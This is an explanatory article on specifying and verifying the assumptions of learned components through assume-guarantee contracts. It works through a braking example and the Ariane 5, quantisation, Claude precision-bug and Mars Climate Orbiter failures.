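# Specifying and verifying the assumptions that learned components rely on in larger systems

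## What a component assumes and how a contract states it

Engineers build large systems out of components, which are parts with defined inputs and outputs that separate teams can build and check independently. Every component works only under certain conditions. A pump needs a supply voltage within some range, and a search routine may need a sorted list. When a programmer writes a component as explicit rules, a careful reader can often infer these conditions from them. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from fitting to data or to a reward, and the conditions it needs are mostly not written down. When one of these conditions is not met, the component usually keeps producing output that looks normal.

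Two related sets of techniques deal with such conditions, and both are older than the current wave of machine learning. Contract-based design gives each component a contract that states what it needs and what it delivers. Assume-guarantee reasoning uses such contracts to prove properties of a whole system one component at a time.

A small invented example illustrates most of the ideas. A car has an automatic braking system with two parts. The distance estimator is a neural network that estimates the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead from each camera image. The braking controller is a few pages of ordinary code that uses this estimate to set the brakes.

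An assumption is a condition on a component's inputs or surroundings that must hold for it to work as intended. For example, the controller assumes that every reading lies between 0 and 100 metres. A guarantee is what the component delivers while its assumptions hold. The property interface is the declared inputs and outputs together with the properties they must have. In this example, each reading must be a decimal number, in metres, between 0 and 100, and a new one must arrive every tenth of a second. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the interface to a neural component to declare much more, including the coordinate system, how long a reading stays valid, how uncertain it is, and what the component outputs when it cannot determine a value.

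### The contract as sets of behaviours

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) follows earlier work in defining an assume-guarantee contract as a triple C = (V, A, G). V is a set of variables, here the reading d and the state of the brakes. A and G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour gives every variable a value at every moment. For the controller, A could contain every behaviour in which d stays between 0 and 100, and G every behaviour in which the brakes come on as soon as d falls below 45.

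Write ⟦M⟧ for all the behaviours that a component M can produce, and not-A for everything outside A. M satisfies the contract when

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ not-A

or in words, when all the behaviours of M that lie in A also lie in G. Nothing follows about the rest. If a reading of 140 arrives and the controller releases the brakes, the controller still satisfies its contract. This looks like a loophole, but it is how the definition assigns fault: the error lies with whatever produced the 140. The other half of the bargain is a valid environment, meaning surroundings whose behaviours all lie in A. Either half alone is worth little. An assumption that no surroundings could ever meet (d below 50 and above 60 at once) makes A empty, and then every component whatsoever satisfies the contract. Xiao and colleagues therefore call a contract compatible only if A is non-empty, and consistent only if some component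 can satisfy it.

We can now check a connection between two components by comparing sets. Suppose the estimator guarantees a reading between 0 and 50 metres and the controller assumes one between 0 and 100. Every number in [0, 50] is also in [0, 100], so the estimator discharges the controller's assumption, meaning that the rest of the system is shown to make it true. If the guarantee is instead 0 to 100 and the assumption 0 to 50, the connection fails, because a reading of 73 satisfies the guarantee but violates the assumption. This check doesn't require inspecting the network or reading the controller's code. A compiler that compares only types would accept both connections, since each side declares a decimal number.

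The comparison covers only declared properties, though. If the estimator reports in feet and the interface doesn't state the unit, [0, 50] still lies inside [0, 100] and the connection passes. A reading of 50 then means that an obstacle is about 15 metres away, and the brakes are off.

Once connected, the two parts form a larger component with its own contract. The assumption about the range of d is no longer needed, because the estimator satisfies it. The estimator still needs a clean lens and the controller still needs working brakes, so both become assumptions of the whole braking system. According to *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018), this operation, called parallel composition, is meant to let suppliers work independently while ensuring that the assembled parts meet the system's contract if each supplier meets its own.

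Refinement determines when one component can replace another. A contract C′ = (V, A′, G′) refines C = (V, A, G) if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee, so that A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Any component that satisfies C′ then also satisfies C, because each of its behaviours lies either in G′, and so in G, or outside A′, and so outside A. For example, an estimator that works in daylight and under street lights, with errors up to 1 metre, can replace one that works only in daylight, with errors up to 2 metres. A newer network with half the average error is not a refinement if it needs a higher-resolution camera, because that is a stronger assumption.

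### Proving something about the whole system

A range is an easy property. Passengers care whether the car stops in time, and that is a property of neither component alone. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also has the property P. Their simplest rule has two premises:

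from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" means no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together. We can prove P for the whole by proving that one part satisfies P under the assumption A and that the other part ensures that A holds.

For the car, let M₁ be the controller together with the car's mechanics, and M₂ the camera with the network. Let P be the property that the car stops before reaching the obstacle, and A the condition that no reading exceeds the true distance by more than 2 metres and that a new reading arrives every tenth of a second. The car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The controller brakes at the first reading below 45 metres. The previous reading was at least 45 metres, so the true distance was then at least 43 metres. The car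 travels 2 metres between readings, so at least 41 metres remain when it starts braking, and it stops at least 1 metre before the obstacle.

That establishes the first premise without examining the network. It also determines how accurate the network has to be. With errors of up to 4 metres, only 39 metres might remain, in which case the car would hit the obstacle.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that the obstacle stands still, the road is dry enough for that braking rate, the brakes respond at once, and at least one reading of 45 or more comes before the first one below it. Benveniste and colleagues observe that designers working on one layer of a system routinely rely on hidden assumptions about the other layers, and that nobody can check a hidden assumption against the actual properties of those layers. Writing out a proof like this one is a fairly reliable way to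 find such assumptions.

The second premise is where learned components cause trouble. Păsăreanu and colleagues judge a formal proof of it infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of a camera under changing light. (Their way round this is to compute the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is still safe.)

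The rule also doesn't allow the proof about M₂ to rely on M₁, but real components often depend on each other. For example, hard braking pitches the nose of the car down and tilts the camera. Suppose that the readings are good only while the braking is gentle, and that the controller brakes gently only while the readings are good. Each guarantee discharges the other's assumption, but this doesn't yet prove that the readings are good or the braking is gentle, because both conditional statements are also true of a car with bad readings and violent braking.

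Induction over time resolves the circularity. The proof shows that both conditions hold at the first step, and that if both have held up to step n, each holds at step n + 1. Both therefore hold at every step. This argument requires a delay somewhere in the loop, because if the braking and the reading each depended on the other at the same instant, there would be no earlier step to argue from. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that rules for circular dependence need induction over time, over the formulas under proof, or over both. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, used induction on the number of messages sent to do the equivalent for programs that exchange messages.

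The induction suits safety properties, which state that nothing bad has happened so far, but it does not carry over directly to claims that something good will eventually happen. For example, two programs that each reply only after the other has written can wait forever without either breaking its contract. To prove such claims, Misra and colleagues used techniques close to those that prove a program terminates.

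### Where the ideas come from

Written conditions on code go back at least to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare, who credited much of the treatment to Robert Floyd, wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R was later called the postcondition. Under one of the rules, if the result proved for one program is the precondition of a second, then the second program's result holds after the two run in sequence.

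Hoare was already concerned with unstated assumptions. On a toy machine whose only integers are 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 1 might not exist, might be 3, or might be 0, depending on how the machine handles overflow. A program that works under one treatment of overflow may fail under another. Hoare advised attempting the proof without using any facts about the particular machine. If the proof fails because it needs such a fact, the programmer can state that fact as a precondition.

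Preconditions suit a program that runs alone, because nothing else changes its variables. For programs that run at the same time and share memory, Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), added a rely-condition, which limits the changes other programs may make while this one runs, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes this one may make. In his worked example, several tasks search a table for the first entry with some property, and all update a shared record of the best position found so far. Each task relies on the others only ever lowering that position, and guarantees to do the same. The tasks can run together because each one's guarantee implies what the others rely on. Jones wanted these conditions settled before anyone wrote the individual tasks, so that a final test could not overturn finished work by exposing a wrong assumption.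 He also allowed any program to be replaced by one with a weaker rely-condition or a stronger guarantee-condition, which is refinement, though he does not call it that.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) popularized the word "contract" and modelled the relation between a calling program and the routine it calls on a deal with a Paris courier. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but need not handle anything heavier. A failed precondition means the caller has a bug, while a failed postcondition means the routine does. Meyer concluded that a routine should not re-test its own precondition, because blind double-checking adds code and therefore more places for bugs. Many programmers resisted this conclusion. Meyer granted, however, that defensive checking may be the only reasonable approach where nobody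 has written the conditions down.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, gave a method for specifying whole systems that run continuously and respond to their surroundings, and a proof rule for combining components. They reasoned that no system behaves as intended in a hostile enough environment, so a useful specification has to include the environment. Benveniste and colleagues date the wider interest in such specifications to the 2000s and to the interface theories of Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger, in which one object specifies both the assumption and the guarantee. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) attached several contracts to one component, to cover what it computes as well as other aspects of its behaviour. In their 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues look for what all these theories share, and reduce a contract to two sets: the components that implement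 it correctly and the environments in which they may run.

### What is different about a learned component

All of this requires someone to write down A and G, and for a network that reads images, usually nobody has. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that developers train such networks on labelled examples, typically without any formal requirement. Writing the requirement afterwards is hard. "The reading is within 2 metres of the true distance" is a clear enough guarantee, but the matching assumption would have to separate the images on which it holds from those on which it does not, and there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

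For small networks, contracts can be proved for some inputs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu describe tests on an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, made of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers into clusters, then used a solver to check whether the network gives the same answer throughout the region around each cluster. They proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of these the proof excluded only particular wrong answers. A typical result is a contract guaranteeing that the network outputs "clear of conflict" for any input within a distance of 0.28 from a certain point. Inputs outside all the regions have no guarantee, and a network that processes camera images has far more than five inputs.

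In practice, most learned components therefore rely on an assumption about a whole distribution, namely that the images in use resemble, as a population, the images in training. When they do not, because it is winter or the car is in another country, the difference is called distribution shift. A single image cannot confirm this assumption and can rarely refute it, since the training data may well have included a few snowy roads. The guarantee is also statistical. Suppose the estimator makes no error above 2 metres on 3,000 test images. We can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a thousand produces such an error (0.999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.05), provided the test images are independent random draws from the conditions the car will meet. At ten images a second, a rate of one in a thousand means a bad reading every 100 seconds on average, whereas the stopping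 proof required that there be none. Zheng and colleagues accept that guarantees will be weaker in this way and argue that contracts for learned components should allow probabilities, sets of possible values and different bounds for different conditions.

A learned component can also fail silently, delivering a wrong result with no error signal. Hoare suggested proving a program correct on condition that it finishes, and relying on the machine to give a warning if it hit a limit such as the size of its numbers. A network has no comparable limit. If there is mud on the lens, the estimator still outputs a number, perhaps 47, with the right type and unit and within the declared range. Zheng and colleagues want such components to output an explicit "unknown" or "degraded" when an assumption fails, which helps only where something can detect the failure.

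### Checking before running, on a test set and in operation

Some assumptions can be checked before the system runs. Comparing [0, 50] with [0, 100] is one such check, and proving that the car stops is another. These checks cover every case within the stated assumptions, but they require written conditions and, for a proof, a model of the parts.

Others need a test set, a collection of inputs with known correct answers. The 2-metre bound is one of these, because engineers can measure the true distances with a laser when they collect the images. A test set can include the mud and the snow if the engineers think of them. The test results are evidence about the inputs in the set and, by statistical inference, about others like them.

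A run-time monitor is a program that checks a condition while the system operates and triggers a response when the condition fails. It works on the actual inputs, including ones nobody foresaw. But it can check only what is observable at that moment, and the true distance usually isn't. As Păsăreanu and colleagues remark, the system uses a network precisely because it has no other access to the value. The monitor can therefore check only for indirect signs of error. It can reject a reading outside the range, or a jump from 45 metres to 90 in a tenth of a second. It can also check images as a group, by comparing the brightness of the last thousand with that of the training images. A constant error of 10 metres would pass all of these checks.

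How a system responds to a violated assumption matters as much as detecting the violation. When the monitor finds one, Zheng and colleagues favour switching to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. Meyer's objection to double-checking has little force here, because it depended on a written contract that assigned the condition to one side, and an unwritten assumption about camera images is assigned to neither.

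The same terms apply when the learned component is a language model. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs such as a web search or a payment service. The harness is the program that runs the model, carries out its calls and passes the results back. It is also a natural place for a monitor. Xiao and colleagues write contracts over the sequence of calls an agent makes. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values in a piece of data, such as the arguments of a call or its result. A harness can check every result against its schema in well under a second, but a wrong result can still pass. For example, if the schema allows any distance from 0 to 100, the harness accepts a result of 47 when the true distance is 12.

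## Ariane 5: a range assumption carried over from an older rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, because a number in its guidance software was too large for the integer meant to hold it. The software had no learned components, but the assumption that failed was a simple range, as in the braking example. The engineers had considered and agreed on it years before.

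### From the horizontal bias to the loss of the launcher

The fault was in the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

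Before launch, an alignment function in the unit works out which way is down and which way is north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. It also calculates a value called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reported what followed on behalf of the Inquiry Board that he chaired:

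1. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the bias grew far beyond its usual values.
2. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit tried to convert the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value was larger, and the conversion caused an operand error.
3. The specification told the unit how to respond to any such exception: report the failure, store the details in memory and shut down the processor. The standby unit did so.
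4. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed for the same reason, leaving no unit to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer interpreted it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, the air forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired.

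Two more assumptions failed after the first. One was that exceptions come from random hardware failures, in which case shutting down the faulty unit makes sense because the spare is almost certainly healthy. But a design error affects both units. The main computer also treated everything it received from the active unit as a measurement. Zheng and colleagues' proposal that components should output an explicit "unknown" works only if the receiver can tell that output from data.

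### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had looked for this kind of fault by analysing every operation that could raise an exception, and they found seven variables at risk of an operand error. They protected the conversions of four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, where its value could not come near the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight.

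Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis. The partners had made the decision jointly, at several contractual levels, but the source code did not refer to the justification, and the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. Anyone who reused the code was therefore unlikely to come across the assumption, even though the partners had agreed to it.

The 40-second period was also carried over from older Ariane rockets. More than ten years earlier, engineers had wanted to be able to restart a countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality.

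Examining the new trajectory would have exposed the problem, but the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. Lions gives no reason for this. Garlington (1997), who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, thought the omission reflected a belief that the two rockets' flight profiles did not differ significantly (*Critique of "Put it in the contract"*). The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, so the tests never covered an Ariane 5 flight.

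Tests of the whole flight control system could also have caught the error. The project originally planned to feed simulated signals to the real units, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. It argued that the units already counted as fully qualified, that the test signals would not be precise enough, that only a model could simulate certain failures, and that the units ran on a 1-millisecond cycle while the simulator ran on a 6-millisecond one. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it better to give up some accuracy and test the real equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, and it failed as it had in flight.

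### The missing contract, and a dispute about it

Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the Ada statement that failed. It divides the bias by a scale constant before converting it. If b is the bias and s the constant, the missing contract on the conversion is

precondition: −32,768 ≤ b / s ≤ 32,767
postcondition: the result is b / s, rounded to the nearest integer.

This is too low-level to be useful to someone choosing a guidance unit for a new rocket. The unit as a whole needs an assumption about its surroundings, such as that b stays between −32,768s and 32,767s on every permitted trajectory while the alignment function runs. Ariane 4 satisfied this assumption, but Ariane 5 did not.

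Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real error was the absence of any such statement. They blamed reuse without a specification, rather than the managers, the programming language or the decision to omit the check, which rested on an analysis that was right for Ariane 4. They proposed that the conversion routine should carry the precondition horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias, and thought this would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched the check on and might have caught the error. The check could also have stayed on in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the workload limit would have allowed it. Most importantly, they argued, reviewers would have compared every call with its precondition and seen the conflict at once.

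Garlington first argued that the proposed precondition was neither correct nor complete. It applies to a routine that takes an integer, but the failure came in the conversion to an integer, before the routine would have started. It also has no lower bound, and the right number for Maximum_bias depends on the scaling. Jézéquel and Meyer's own article shows how easy it is to state a bound incorrectly. One web version gives the limit as 2 to the power 15, for a signed integer, but the version titled *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) gives 2 to the power 16, for an unsigned one. A reviewer who relied on the latter would have approved a scaled value of 40,000, which exceeds the signed limit.

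Slips in a two-page magazine article are easy to correct and do not damage its argument much, but Garlington's other objections are harder to answer. In an earlier draft of the critique (Garlington, 1997), he listed five requirements for a review to catch the fault. Somebody had to write the correct precondition, and the reviewers had to have the expertise to see the problem, read the code and not just other documents, pick out this precondition from a great many, and know enough about Ariane 5 to notice the violation. The specification lacked the information needed for the last of these. The same gap undermines the argument that testing would have caught the fault, because a check that runs only on Ariane 4 data never fires. In flight, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, but the unit had already raised one and the project lacked a sensible response to it.

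Garlington also argued that contracts were unnecessary because a full system test would have been enough. The fault occurred on a normal flight with no previous failure, and testers could hardly have missed a complete shutdown. The simulations run after the accident support him on this.

Jézéquel and Meyer show that the fatal assumption can be stated in one line and was missing from the place where an engineer reusing the module would look. Lions had similarly concluded that declaring the unit's operating restrictions should be mandatory and would have helped to identify the conflict with the new trajectory. This counts against Garlington's suggestion that a contract would have made little difference. But a declared restriction supplies only one of the two ranges that must be compared, and the project had deliberately left out the other, so "probably yes" is stronger than the evidence supports.

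Jézéquel denied that the article had claimed contracts were either sufficient or necessary. In a reply he published with comments from Dewar and others, he wrote that contracts alone were neither, and that the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Garlington's critique does not refute that last point. Meyer went further and called Design by Contract "a necessary condition" for avoiding more such failures, in a passage quoted in Garlington's newsgroup post of August 1997.

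The remedies in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) cover both ranges. The agency undertook to pass information about each piece of equipment's normal and failure behaviour up to the system level, and information about its use in flight down to the equipment level. It also undertook to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, to stop shutting down the processor when a fault occurs, and to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

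### How engineers catch range faults

Some languages, such as Ada, let a programmer attach a range to a type. In an example with invented numbers, Garlington declares a bias between −25 and 25 and maps it onto the 16-bit integers, so that 25 becomes 32,767 and an Ariane 4 maximum of 20 becomes 26,214. A bias above 25 raises an error unless someone has switched the checks off. The programmer has to know the limit of 25 in advance.

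Interval analysis examines code without running it. The analyser assigns each variable an interval of possible values and works out how every operation changes that interval. Suppose a program computes n = 250 × v, where v is the horizontal velocity in metres per second, and stores n in a 16-bit integer. If the engineers declare that v lies in [0, 100], n lies in [0, 25,000], which fits. If the maximum velocity is five times as high, n lies in [0, 125,000] and the analyser reports a possible overflow. It also reports a possible overflow if nobody has declared a range for v.

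Simple intervals can overestimate the range of a result. For x in [0, 10], the analyser may compute x − x as [−10, 10], although the answer is always 0, and so raise a false alarm. Practical tools use more refined versions of the idea, known as abstract interpretation. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that reports every possible run-time error but sometimes raises false alarms. Cousot and Cousot (2001) say in *Verification of Embedded Software* that an analysis of this kind found the origin of the Ariane error after the accident.

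Whether an analyser would have helped beforehand depends on the declared inputs. Cousot (2007) says verification covers executions in "any admissible execution environment", so someone has to specify which environments are admissible. Given Ariane 4's velocity range, a sufficiently precise analyser would have passed the conversion as safe, but without any range it would have listed the conversion as a risk. The engineers identified the same risk in their manual analysis, then dismissed it with an argument about margins.

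A run-time check can be written without predicting the inputs, but it must specify a limit and a response. The Ariane conversion effectively had such a check, because the processor detected the overflow, but the specified response led to the rocket's destruction. Replacing the value with 32,767 would have been harmless here because the bias was not needed after lift-off.

Engineers can test a component with representative inputs without a stated limit or an analysis of its code, but someone must know the conditions it will operate under. For Ariane 5, this meant knowing the rocket's trajectory.

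### The same fault in an 8-bit network

Engineers often store the numbers inside a neural network as 8-bit integers to save memory and time, which they call quantisation. They choose a step s and an offset z, and store a number x as

q = round(x / s) + z, clipped to the range −128 to 127.

The network later recovers x as approximately s × (q − z). With a step s of 0.05 and an offset z of 0, the representable range is −6.40 to 6.35. Inside that range, rounding changes a number by at most 0.025. An activation (an intermediate value in the network) of 9.0 should become 180 but is clipped to 127, so the next layer receives 6.35. The error is 2.65, and no exception occurs. If two competing activations are 9.0 and 7.0, both become 6.35 and the difference between them is lost.

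Engineers usually choose the step by recording activations on a sample of inputs, called a calibration set. If no activation in the sample exceeds 6.3, a step of 0.05 looks right, as the 16-bit integer did for Ariane 4. Different inputs can break the assumption that activations stay within the sampled range, for example if they come from a new camera or from software that supplies pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network trained on values from 0 to 1.

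Interval analysis is of limited use here. Consider a layer that adds up 100 inputs between −6.40 and 6.35, each multiplied by a weight between −0.5 and 0.5. Its output could in principle reach 320. Covering that range would take a step of about 2.5, which would round most ordinary activations to zero. Engineers therefore tend to accept a range that holds for the calibration set. A run-time monitor can count clipped values and raise an alarm when the clipping rate rises, but the count doesn't show whether a particular clipped value changed the answer.

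### Mismatched precision in a language model

Two parts of a program can also treat the same number differently even when it is well within range. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded the answers of its Claude language models in August and early September 2025. One involved numerical precision, and the other two were a routing error and a misconfigured server.

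A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. Claude computed these probabilities as 16-bit floating-point numbers. On Google's TPU chips, a default setting let the compiler convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable then ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones, so the most probable token could be excluded from the choice.

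For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4006 and 0.4002. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic used, both round to about 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum at 32 bits, it gets 0.4006. A second step that keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4006 then rejects both.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that when the model was set to always pick the most probable token, that token occasionally went missing, and it added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The software used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. This search was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least probable of these, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations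 it returned completely wrong results.

Meyer's rule assigns blame differently in these two cases. The compiler behaved as its setting allowed, so the mismatch was the caller's mistake. The sampling code relied on equal precision, but nothing enforced it. The approximate search was itself at fault because it broke its guarantee.

Anthropic confirmed that the search bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believed that it might have affected some requests to two other models. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The company's evaluations did not capture the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so occasional wrong tokens barely changed the scores. Anthropic switched to an exact search, standardised some further operations on 32 bits with a small loss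 of efficiency, and developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken implementations.

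## Mars Climate Orbiter: a declared unit that nobody checked

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars after a flight of more than nine months. A program on the ground had written the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force-seconds, and the navigation software read the same numbers as newton-seconds. The specification for the file stated the unit, but nobody found the mismatch until after the spacecraft was lost. The engineers who reused a guidance system on Ariane 5, by contrast, had little chance of coming across the assumption that failed.

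### How the factor of 4.45 reached the trajectory

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn a spacecraft by spinning in the opposite direction. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array gradually sped the wheels up, so the spacecraft periodically slowed them and fired its thrusters to stay steady. Each firing also changed its velocity slightly, which the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had to account for.

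After a firing, the spacecraft sent data to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") processed them and wrote the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, to a file. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. (A later case study, NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), has the ground software increasing the figures by this factor, which is the wrong way round, because the same impulse is a smaller number in pound-seconds.)

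Suppose one firing delivers 2 pound-seconds, or 8.9 newton-seconds. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so its velocity changes by 8.9 / 629 metres per second, or about 14.1 millimetres per second. The navigation software reads the 2 as newton-seconds and calculates a change of only 3.2 millimetres per second. Uncorrected for 100 days, that error of 11 millimetres per second puts the spacecraft about 95 kilometres from its calculated position. Tracking from Earth corrects some of this, but the firings also came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel out the push of sunlight, then dropped the flip without telling the navigators.

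In contract terms, SM_FORCES guaranteed newton-seconds and the navigation software assumed them. The two declarations matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. SM_FORCES broke its own guarantee, unlike Ariane 5's guidance unit, which did what its specification required but in conditions the specification did not cover. Finding a broken guarantee requires checking the component's actual output.

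### The missing test and the warnings in flight

NASA's Board found that the developers had not properly used the interface specification in writing or testing SM_FORCES, and that nobody appeared to have tested the software end to end. In a short end-to-end test, an engineer could have fed in a firing of known strength, such as the 8.9 newton-seconds above, and checked whether the navigation software reported a velocity change of 14 millimetres per second or 3.

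*Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000) records that the project checked the software module, and later the navigation algorithms, but missed the error both times. The report doesn't explain why in detail, but a test of one module can easily pass if whoever works out the expected answers also works in pounds. The project had also not identified the software as critical to the mission, so the software received less review than it might have. Tom Gavin of JPL, quoted in NASA's case study, thought the real problem was that he and his colleagues had never examined the whole chain and caught the mistake, rather than that a programmer had made it.

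Warnings also appeared during the flight. For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's attitude. They relied on emails from the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, to learn when the thrusters were firing, and estimated the effects themselves. The files became usable in April 1999, and within about a week the navigators could see that they understated the firings' effects. The navigators pursued the problem by email and did not file a formal anomaly report, which would have obliged somebody to resolve it.

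The error was hard to detect partly because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and the Earth. Navigators measure velocity from the Doppler shift of the spacecraft's radio signal, which shows only motion along that line. Even so, orbit calculations that used only Doppler data consistently put the arrival closer to Mars than other calculations did, and nobody resolved the difference.

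On 15 September the spacecraft made its last planned course correction, meant to bring it within 226 kilometres of Mars at its closest approach. Over the next week the navigators' estimate of that distance fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had not prepared one. After the spacecraft was lost, calculations with the correct units put the closest approach at 57 kilometres. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the velocity discrepancies on 27 September, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

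### Why simple checks pass

In the invented firing, the file contains 2.0 where it should contain 8.9. Both are decimal numbers, so the file passes a type check. It also passes a range check that allows impulses from 0 to 50 newton-seconds, because dividing any value in that range by 4.45 leaves it in the range. If genuine firings lie between 1 and 40 newton-seconds, a check with those limits catches the error only for firings below 4.45 newton-seconds.

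Comparing the number with another source works better. The orbiter also calculated its velocity changes on board, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA's Board thought that comparing these data with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. In the example, the spacecraft reports 14.1 millimetres per second and the ground file implies 3.2. One discrepancy could have many causes, but if the ratio is 4.45 across ten firings of different sizes, an engineer should soon suspect the units.

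The spacecraft also used a model of how strongly its thrusters push, so the onboard figure is a second calculation rather than a measurement. If that model were wrong, the two figures could agree and both be wrong. Doppler tracking does measure the motion, but only along the line to Earth, as described above. If the thrust makes an angle of 80 degrees with that line, Doppler shows only 17% of the velocity change, or 2.5 millimetres per second, compared with the 0.6 that the navigation software predicts. The discrepancy shrinks from 11 millimetres per second to 1.9, and navigators have to distinguish it from every other small error in the tracking.

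### Units as exponents

A program can also use dimensional analysis to check units without any measurements. It represents the dimension of each quantity as a list of exponents for length, mass and time, in that order. A velocity is (1, 0, −1) because it is a length divided by a time. A mass is (0, 1, 0), a force is (1, 1, −2) and an impulse is (1, 1, −1).

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) set out the usual rules in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, so an impulse divided by a mass is (1, 1, −1) − (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, −1), a velocity. A square root halves the exponents. Quantities can be added, subtracted or compared only if their exponents are equal, and a sum keeps those exponents.

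These rules catch mistakes that a compiler accepts. The description of *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"* contains a line of robot code that should compute the length of a diagonal, √(x² + y²), but computes √(x² + y + y). The first term is in square metres and the others are in metres, so the addition is illegal. Testing could miss this bug because y + y equals y² when y is 2, and the answer is nearly right when y is close to 2.

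Checking exponents alone would not have caught the orbiter's unit error, because a pound-second and a newton-second are both (1, 1, −1). They measure the same kind of quantity on different scales. To catch a wrong scale, the checker must also store the size of the unit. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) stores its base-10 logarithm, so a metre has scale 0, a centimetre −2 and a millisecond −3. Logarithms add when units multiply, which keeps the constraints simple enough for a program to solve. A centimetre per millisecond has scale −2 − (−3) = 1, so it equals 10 metres per second. In this scheme a newton-second has scale 0 and a pound-second about 0.65, and a checker given both units would reject the assignment.

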